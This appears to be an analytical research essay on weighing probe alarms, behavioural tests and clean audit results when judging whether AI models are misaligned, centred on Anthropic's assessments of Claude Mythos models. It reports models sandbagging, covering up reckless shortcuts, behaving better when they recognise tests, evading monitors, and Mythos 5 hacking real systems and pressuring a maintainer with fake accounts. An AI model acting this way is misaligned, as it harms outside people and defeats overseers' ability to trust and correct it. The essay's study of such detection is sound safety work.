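According to Haralambiev, probes caught the Liar at least 95% of the time and the Fanatic almost never. The detailed figures for one probe are less clear-cut. In the middle layers, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the original, harmless model 33%. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio, relative to the harmless model, of about 2.9 for the Liar and 0.6 for the Fanatic. In other layers, the probe flagged the harmless model 48% or 83% of the time. The probe is noisy, but it gives no reason to suspect the Fanatic more than an ordinary model.

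Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can recognise the inputs that trigger misbehaviour if the trigger is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function. A question about weight is far more predictable than that, so the theorem doesn't explain the experiment.

The Fanatic may not be misaligned by the definition used here, because it believes its hostility is helpful and so is not knowingly pursuing an unintended goal. A developer would still want to withdraw it, because behaviour this bad justifies action whatever the probe shows.

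If only one of the two methods catches many of the misaligned models, the agreement rule detects fewer of them than the worked example suggests. For example, if the behavioural test catches every misaligned model that the probe misses, and the overall detection rates stay the same, the rule detects 30% of misaligned models instead of 40%.

### Experiments that combine the methods

A probe's accuracy by itself doesn't show how much it adds to other evidence. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probes separated sabotage from honest steps with an AUROC of 98.7% in one set of agent tasks, and the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions reached 97.7%. The two methods could still miss the same steps, in which case using both would gain nothing. According to Natarajan and colleagues, a benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) measures what probes add by comparing text-reading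 monitors alone with the same monitors combined with probes. It also confirmed that the probes pick up misleading correlations.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports results for monitors that combine activations with visible text. It tested them on two datasets, one containing high-stakes requests and the other containing requests that a model might refuse. The monitors had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, respectively, and detected 64% and 72% of the positive cases with thresholds set for 5% false alarms. Gao concludes that activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates in these two settings.

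The combination did not help in a third setting, where attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. With thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms, the activation monitor produced 18.7% and the combined monitor 20.0%. Doubling the false-alarm rate halves the likelihood ratio of an alarm, so a developer who relied on the intended rate would overestimate the strength of the evidence about twofold.

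Gao also proves a limit on what activations can add. For a given model, the activations are a fixed function of the text it processes, so an ideal reader with all that text could learn nothing more from them about what the model will do. Real monitors are far from ideal, so a probe may still help. The limit doesn't apply to the identical denials, because there the question is which of two models produced the text, and the text is the same for both.

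*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evidence from a model's internals helps an investigator find bad behaviour. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. In each investigation, an AI agent could chat with one model and use one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

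With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The effect of tools that read or alter internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models with the same training against confession that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference.
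- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points.

The most successful tool, which reached 58.0%, needed no access to internals. It used a helper model to write many text openings for the target to complete.

An internal signal was most useful as a lead for the agent to follow up in conversation. One group of models was biased against AI regulation, and the agent identified this in only 1 of 16 runs by chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 when it could follow up on AI governance themes found by a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into recognisable themes. But steering the models' activations towards honesty often made them admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3% as it chased these false leads.

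Every model in AuditBench has a behaviour to find, and the benchmark doesn't penalise the nine wrong guesses that may accompany a right one. It can therefore rank tools by how well they find a behaviour known to be present, but it gives no false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio for a finding.

*AgentDecept* has both honest and deceptive runs, but it counts detections per run and false alarms per turn, which can make a probe look much better than it is. Runs averaged 16 turns across the models in the benchmark. If false alarms on different turns are independent, a rate of 2% per turn becomes 28% per run, since 1 − 0.98¹⁶ is 0.28. An alarm from the falsification probe then has a likelihood ratio of about 2, not 28. If the worked example used that probe, two positive findings would leave the probability of misalignment at 30% instead of 85%.

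The true figure lies between these. If the false alarms all cluster in a few runs, the rate per run could be as low as 2%. Some clustering is likely, because whatever sets off the probe on one turn may still be in the conversation on the next. Counting how many of the benchmark's 295 runs without falsification set off the probe at least once would give the rate per run directly.

*AgentDecept* also tests a rule that acts on any one of several findings. It trains probes for falsification, concealing a problem, and evasive wording, and its combined detector fires when any of the three does. At the same 2% setting, the falsification probe alone caught 21 of 37 runs, while the combined detector caught 14 of 39. Each added probe is another chance of a false alarm, so a combined detector generally needs stricter thresholds to keep the same false-alarm rate. Here the stricter thresholds seem to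 have lost more detections than the extra probes added, because all but two of the deceptive runs involved falsification.

### Measuring false alarms that coincide

None of these experiments measures how often a probe and a behavioural test both fire on a sound model. A direct count would take a lot of data. Gao gives the number of independent sound cases a developer needs to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of α with 95% confidence:

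m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

For a rate of 5%, the answer is 59. One of Gao's datasets had only 23, too few even for a limit of 10%, so the monitor could not set a threshold. The same formula gives the number of sound cases needed to show that the joint rate is below α, if none of them has a joint alarm. For the 0.1% in the worked example, that number is 2,995. Repeated runs of one scenario don't count as separate cases, because they may all share the same fault.

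The joint false-alarm rate can be estimated with less testing. It is the share of sound models that misbehave multiplied by the share of those on which the probe also fires, or 5% × 2% in the worked example. If a developer can deliberately produce examples of innocent misbehaviour, the only unknown is how often the probe fires on them, and 149 examples without an alarm would show that this rate is below 2%. The rate determines whether it is worth requiring both findings. If the probe fires on 2% of the examples, a model with both findings has an 89% chance of being unsound. That chance falls to 62% if the probe fires on 10% of the examples, and to 45% if it fires on 20%, which is no higher than after a probe alarm alone.

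*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one way to make such examples. In one version of a task, a model has a hidden instruction to send money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. In the other, the model pays the friend back, and the researchers then change the same letter of the friend's address throughout the record, so the payment looks the same in both versions. They devised the pair to test whether a forensic report would incriminate only the guilty model, but a developer could also run a probe on the innocent version and count the alarms.

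An edited record is an artificial mistake, so a developer should add natural ones. The confusion over the shutdown instruction is a good candidate because it is alarming but harmless. Gupta and colleagues recommend control examples that are false without being deceptive, such as sarcasm and honest errors. *AgentDecept* could supply more controls. Each of its 477 tasks under pressure is paired with a version without pressure, and its auditor doesn't count a failure as deception if the agent reports it truthfully. A probe that fires on these honest failures is responding to trouble in the task, which may also be what makes a sound model misbehave.

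### Evidence that persuades people to act

Another reason to require misbehaviour, apart from error rates, is that people may not act on an alarm alone. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research predicts that alarms from internals will rarely persuade anyone to take strong action. Greenblatt imagines a method that accurately reports what a model knows. The method predicts that a proposed action will have terrible consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident, but humans can't see how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that the warning would convince the relevant people, even if strong theory and experiments supported the method.

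This claim is about persuasion and doesn't change the probabilities. In the worked example, if a company's leaders would act on a 40% chance of misalignment, they should act on the probe alarm without waiting for the behavioural test.

Their reluctance may still be partly reasonable, because they may doubt the probe's error rates. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an even chance that the probe can't detect misalignment at all and fires on 2% of models whether or not they are misaligned. That doubt only halves the likelihood ratio, from 40 to about 20. Suppose instead that the sceptic is sure the probe detects 80% of misaligned models but thinks there is an even chance that it fires on half of sound ones. The ratio then falls to 3, and an alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 2% to only 6%. Evidence about false alarms should therefore come first, because it would do much more to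 persuade a sceptic than demonstrations that the probe catches model organisms.

Behavioural evidence is easier to trust because people can read the transcript themselves, but the ten harmless cases show how easily a transcript misleads. Greenblatt adds that even solid behavioural evidence may not be enough.

The post describes several uses for internals despite this. They can help people interpret misbehaviour that has already occurred, and staff who believe the alarm can adjust how they use the model. They can also lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly bad, much as the sparse autoencoder led the agent in *AuditBench*. Greenblatt warns against searching too hard for such an input, since that might make any model look misaligned. For instance, if a sound model misbehaves in 5% of scenarios and a misaligned one in 50%, independently each time, then 64% of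 sound models and nearly all misaligned ones will misbehave at least once in 20 scenarios. A report that the model misbehaved somewhere in those 20 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 10 for misbehaviour in a single scenario. Investigators can avoid this loss of evidence by reporting how many scenarios they tried and in how many the model misbehaved.

Greenblatt also suggests that internal evidence could trigger a developer's existing commitments, perhaps even a legally binding contract. Such a commitment matters most when the evidence would not persuade people at the time. If its drafters also require visible misbehaviour because internal evidence is unpersuasive, they remove much of its value. They could instead agree in advance on the probe, its threshold, the control examples and the response to each result. A probe alarm could immediately lead to closer monitoring and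 a behavioural test. Misbehaviour in that test could lead to withdrawal if the probe had fired on almost none of the examples of innocent misbehaviour.

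## The assessment of Claude Mythos Preview: many findings that all say "safe"

Most safety assessments of AI models find no problems. A developer runs several checks, none of them finds a hidden goal, and the developer has to decide how much confidence their agreement should add. Anthropic faced this decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a small group of partners because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) puts the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models" that the model might act on its own in ways that later lead to serious harm.

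The verdict on the model's goals draws on several sources, which Anthropic calls "often independent":

- an alignment audit, which put the model in staged scenarios and looked for misconduct
- pilot use, meaning records of the model's real work inside the company
- monitoring of training, which covered both the training tasks and the model's behaviour on them
- experience with earlier Claude models, which had shown no signs of a hidden goal after release
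- covert-capability tests, which measure how well the model keeps a secret or carries out a hidden task
- a limited amount of white-box work, which examines a model's internals

Anthropic starts from a "moderately strong" belief, based on earlier models and the training process, that training would not produce a model with consistent bad goals. The audit and pilot use then found one worrying habit. When a technical obstacle blocked a task, the model sometimes ignored instructions and took reckless measures to get past it, and in rare cases early versions seemed to cover this up. Nobody found a sign of a hidden goal. This could mean that the model has no dangerous tendencies unknown to Anthropic, that it concealed them, or that the checks never brought them out. Anthropic uses the covert-capability tests to argue against concealment and pilot use to argue that the checks covered the situations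 that matter. Without multiplying probabilities, it concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk.

This argument is stronger than counting clean results because the covert-capability tests are evidence about how often the other checks would miss a misaligned model.

### What a clean result is worth

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

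miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If a test misses 20% of misaligned models and raises a false alarm on 2% of sound ones, the ratio is 0.204, so a clean result divides the odds of misalignment by about 5. Raising the false-alarm rate to 10% only moves the ratio to 0.222. The strength of a clean result therefore depends almost entirely on the miss rate, whereas the strength of an alarm depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. When a probe and a behavioural test both fire, the concern is that they share false alarms. When clean results agree, the developer has to worry that the tests miss the same misaligned models.

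Suppose a developer runs four tests that each miss 20% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If the misses are independent, a misaligned model passes all four with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so four clean results divide the odds of misalignment by 625. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. If each test still misses 20% overall, a misaligned model passes all four about 10% of the time, and four clean results divide the odds by only about 10.

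| Clean tests | Factor if misses are independent | Factor if 10% of misaligned models pass everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 625 | 10 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 10 |

With a 2% prior, four clean tests lower the probability of misalignment to 0.003% in the middle column and 0.2% in the last. One test alone lowers it to 0.4%, so in the last column the other three only halve it. Adding more tests with the same weakness cannot reduce the odds of misalignment by more than a factor of 10 in total. If 2% of misaligned models passed every test instead of 10%, the same four tests would reduce the odds by a factor of 47.

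### Awareness of being tested

The most obvious way for a misaligned model to pass every test is to notice that it is being tested. A model may not write down this suspicion, so Anthropic looked for signs of it in Claude Mythos Preview's internals. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* highlights one result from the model's system card, the document that describes its testing. In about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural tests, Anthropic found a suspicion of being tested that the model had not written down.

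That figure is not a miss rate, because a sound model may suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The developer needs to know whether the suspicion changes behaviour, and researchers can use an internal method to check this by experiment. They find the activation pattern associated with awareness of a test, suppress it, and rerun the same scenarios. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised the test, misconduct should appear.

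When Anthropic did this, some forms of misbehaviour became modestly more common, notably going along with harmful instructions and helping with misuse. The audit had therefore made the model look somewhat better in these respects than it was. The effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation was limited. These behaviours matter more for the hypothesis of a hidden goal, and the audit's clean results on them held up.

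Used this way, the internal method adds more confidence than another ordinary test would. In the invented example, suppose suppression would expose 70% of the misaligned models that recognise every test. Adding it then cuts the joint miss rate from 10% to 3%, so a clean result raises the factor from 10 to 33, whereas a fifth ordinary test would leave it at 10.

The gain depends on the 70% figure, which nobody has measured for Mythos Preview. If suppression exposed only 20% of such models, the factor would rise to about 12. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably detect this kind of misalignment. It also says it did not use the technique in its most realistic audits, which gave the model real tools and sometimes copies of the company's own code. A developer could estimate the figure by testing suppression on model organisms trained to misbehave only when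 they think nobody is testing them.

Results from more recent models show why the size of the effect matters more than how often models are aware of a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released later in 2026, Anthropic reported that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card barely indicates which way those choices went or by how much.

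A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, measured this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Suppose an auditor ran this task four times. If the runs are independent, Fable 5.2 would get through without cheating 19% of the time without the added line and 75% of the time with it. A clean record would then divide the odds by 5.3 without the line and by 1.3 with it. The experiment is tentative and covers one environment, and a prompt that announces a benchmark is a cruder hint than most audits give. But a developer would learn much more from applying the same check to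 any test than from an awareness rate.

Anthropic relies most on records from pilot use because real work is not a test, and it calls these records "inherently immune" to test awareness. But a model that expects to be watched could still behave well during real work. Anthropic concedes that a model could in principle decide that getting caught is too risky and behave well for months after release, though it thinks this very unlikely for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the one before Mythos Preview. Pilot use also consists mostly of ordinary tasks, so a goal that arises only in extreme situations may never appear.

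### Evidence that fails together

Test awareness is one of many shared causes of error. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that correlated evidence could produce a badly overconfident safety assessment even if every individual finding is right. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the safety research on their successors. In their example, an agent has written ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden objective. Treated as independent, the ten papers make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

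As an invented example, suppose the prior probability that the model is scheming is 20%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Ten independent results would reduce the probability of scheming to 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce all ten results anyway, the probability is 2.5%, about a hundred times higher.

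Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents, which share weights and training data; the human reviewers, who share biases; and the research process, with its common assumptions and methods. They add that groups of findings can be dependent even when no two of them are. Suppose there are three tests and four equally common types of misaligned model. All three tests miss the first type, and each test also misses a different one of the other three. Each test then misses half of all misaligned models, and any two tests jointly miss a quarter, as independent tests would. But all three also jointly miss a quarter, where independent tests would miss an eighth. A developer who checked the tests only in pairs would find no dependence and would overstate the evidence by a factor of two.

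To handle this, Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which engineers already use in safety cases. These diagrams show which evidence depends on which assumptions, so that doubt about one assumption weakens everything that rests on it. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the diagram, but someone would have to be trusted to choose them.

Several items in the Mythos Preview assessment would share a line in such a diagram. Because of a technical error, the code that scored the model during training could see its written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Such training can teach a model to leave unwelcome thoughts out of its reasoning. If that happened, it would have weakened the audit, the training monitors and the covert-capability tests, since all of them rely partly on what the model writes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6, so it could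 also weaken the argument from earlier models. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error had any such effect.

Claude models also graded much of the evidence about Claude models. Anthropic considered whether they might cover for each other and thought it unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important problems that the graders had missed. They selected a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling or other methods that didn't use the graders' scores. This reading is a check on the graders, but it would work less well for problems that the researchers also tend to overlook.

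Outside review helps only as far as the reviewers have evidence of their own. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitors that watch Mythos Preview's work at Anthropic. The best attack strategy got past them almost every time, which gives direct information about a miss rate. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a later report, from August 2026, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have redacted the review and chose not to. A review like this can catch faulty reasoning, but if the underlying data are wrong, the reviewers will be misled along with the company.

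### When more clean tests lower confidence

Doubts about independence can limit the value of clean results, and can even make a long run of them lower confidence in a program, as Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao showed in their work on the reliability of safety-critical software. Suppose testers think there is a 90% chance that a program fails once in 10,000 uses on average, which is acceptable. They think there is a 9% chance that it fails once in 1,000 uses, and a 1% chance that it fails that often but the tests are so alike that they amount to one test repeated. After 5,000 clean tests, the probability that the program is acceptable rises to 98%. After 50,000, it falls to 38%. An acceptable program should fail about five times in 50,000 independent tests, so a perfect record is better evidence of repetitive testing than of a good program.

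Sound AI models also slip now and then. Suppose a sound model fails each test 5% of the time for harmless reasons, and 10% of misaligned models recognise every test and never fail. With a 2% prior, the probability of misalignment is:

| Clean tests in a row | Probability of misalignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.6% |
| 45 | 2.0% |
| 60 | 4.2% |

After 45 clean tests, the developer is no more confident that the model is safe than before testing. A long clean record becomes suspicious, just as a long run of unanimous witnesses can suggest a biased line-up. This happens only if a sound model's harmless slips are independent of each other. If a sound model either has some quirk that makes it fail or doesn't, a long clean record is no longer suspicious.

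By this reasoning, Mythos Preview's imperfect record is mildly reassuring. A model that recognised every check and always behaved well would have no reckless shortcuts on its record. The reassurance is limited, because a model could guard one goal carefully and still be careless about getting past a permissions error.

### Would the assessment have caught a hidden goal?

Anthropic's conclusion depends on the claim that its checks would probably have exposed a Mythos Preview with consistent bad goals. In 2026, a Redwood Research post challenged the assessment on this point, mainly disputing its reliability rather than its verdict. The post describes current assessments as not yet critical, since models at this level seem unlikely "on priors" to cause a catastrophe.

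If the prior probability of a dangerous hidden goal is 0.1%, it matters little whether clean results divide the odds by 10 or by 625, because the risk is tiny either way. If a later, more capable model has a prior of 30%, dividing the odds by 10 leaves a 4% risk, while dividing them by 625 leaves 0.07%. A developer who gets used to trusting the assessment when the risk is low mainly because of the prior will trust it too much when the prior rises.

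Anthropic considers the assessment reliable partly because Mythos Preview is bad at hiding things. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning. Earlier models had almost never succeeded. In another test, it could not reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. Anthropic argues that such a model would have given itself away during the audit, pilot use or training.

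The weak point is that a model which recognises tests could also do badly on purpose. Anthropic thinks the model could probably tell that the SHADE-Arena tasks were tests, and admits that it cannot rule out deliberate underperformance. In a separate evaluation of AI research skills, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse-scoring answer to look less suspicious. However, its scores on the secret tasks fit the trend across model generations, and matching that trend on purpose, without writing down a plan, would take a skill that no other evidence suggests it has. The password results fit less well, since Opus 4.6 was better than Mythos Preview at keeping the password, which surprised Anthropic. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the shared cause, because the evidence that the model can't fool tests also comes from tests.

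Anthropic has also tested its audit on model organisms in four exercises. The audit succeeded in three and missed the most recent model, which inserted bugs into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. One miss in four is compatible with a true miss rate from under 1% to about 80%, even if these models were a fair sample of what might go wrong. However, Anthropic's training monitors would have flagged the data used to create the model that the audit missed, and its monitors on deployed models caught the harmful behaviour. This is the best evidence in the update that the sources are at least partly independent.

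Anthropic considers the miss a special case. It distinguishes coherent misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. Audits are better at finding the coherent kind because they have more chances to observe it. The miss rate therefore differs greatly between the two, so the same clean audit can be strong evidence against a general hidden goal but weak evidence against a narrow one.

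The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, reads the exercise more pessimistically, as confirmation that a misaligned model would pass every evaluation using fairly simple strategies if it settled on them in training without anyone noticing. Thezvi still accepts Anthropic's view of this particular model. These positions are consistent, because a test can be easy to beat even if the model taking it has given no reason to think it is trying to beat it.

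Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises a separate objection, that a bad tendency could pass between copies of a model after testing, through shared material such as a codebase. Anthropic's tests could then be accurate and still miss the danger, because the model could change later. Redwood thinks this is quite unlikely for current models, which are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Anthropic answers that copies communicate mainly through text that monitors or employees can read, so a dangerous message would probably be noticed before it spread far.

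AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in any model it tested, including Mythos Preview. It also gave models a record in which an attempt at sabotage had already begun, and said those results warranted close attention. In a similar test by one of Anthropic's partners, an early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. The absence of unprompted sabotage is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when sabotage is already under way.

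### The incidents of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, none of which involved Mythos Preview. The models involved were Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

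Mythos 5, a later model, did the worst damage. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Separately, in a July exercise run by AISI, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

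Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditing missed it because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. If the rate in AISI's exercise is typical, ten independent runs of a suitable scenario would have missed the behaviour only about 10% of the time, but any number of runs of unsuitable scenarios could have missed it.

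With Mythos 5, awareness of being tested worked the other way round, as a seemingly innocent explanation for misconduct. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but later withdrew its support. When its researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The paper advises evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says that nothing is real.

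Anthropic checked whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as fake.

None of this shows that Mythos Preview had a hidden goal. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no attempts to coordinate or evade oversight. The recklessness was an extreme form of the habit that the April update had described. The incidents are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest for the hypothesis that a model knowingly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. But a model that attacks strangers while able to say that they are real comes uncomfortably close to doing that.

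They do weaken the argument from earlier models. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, three months before Anthropic cited the lack of warning signs from its previous models. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and nobody found it until August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. It involved a pre-release version and no hidden goal, so it does not contradict what the update said about those models. But in April the lack of warnings was partly due to searches that had not been done, and a search that has not been done leaves the odds unchanged.
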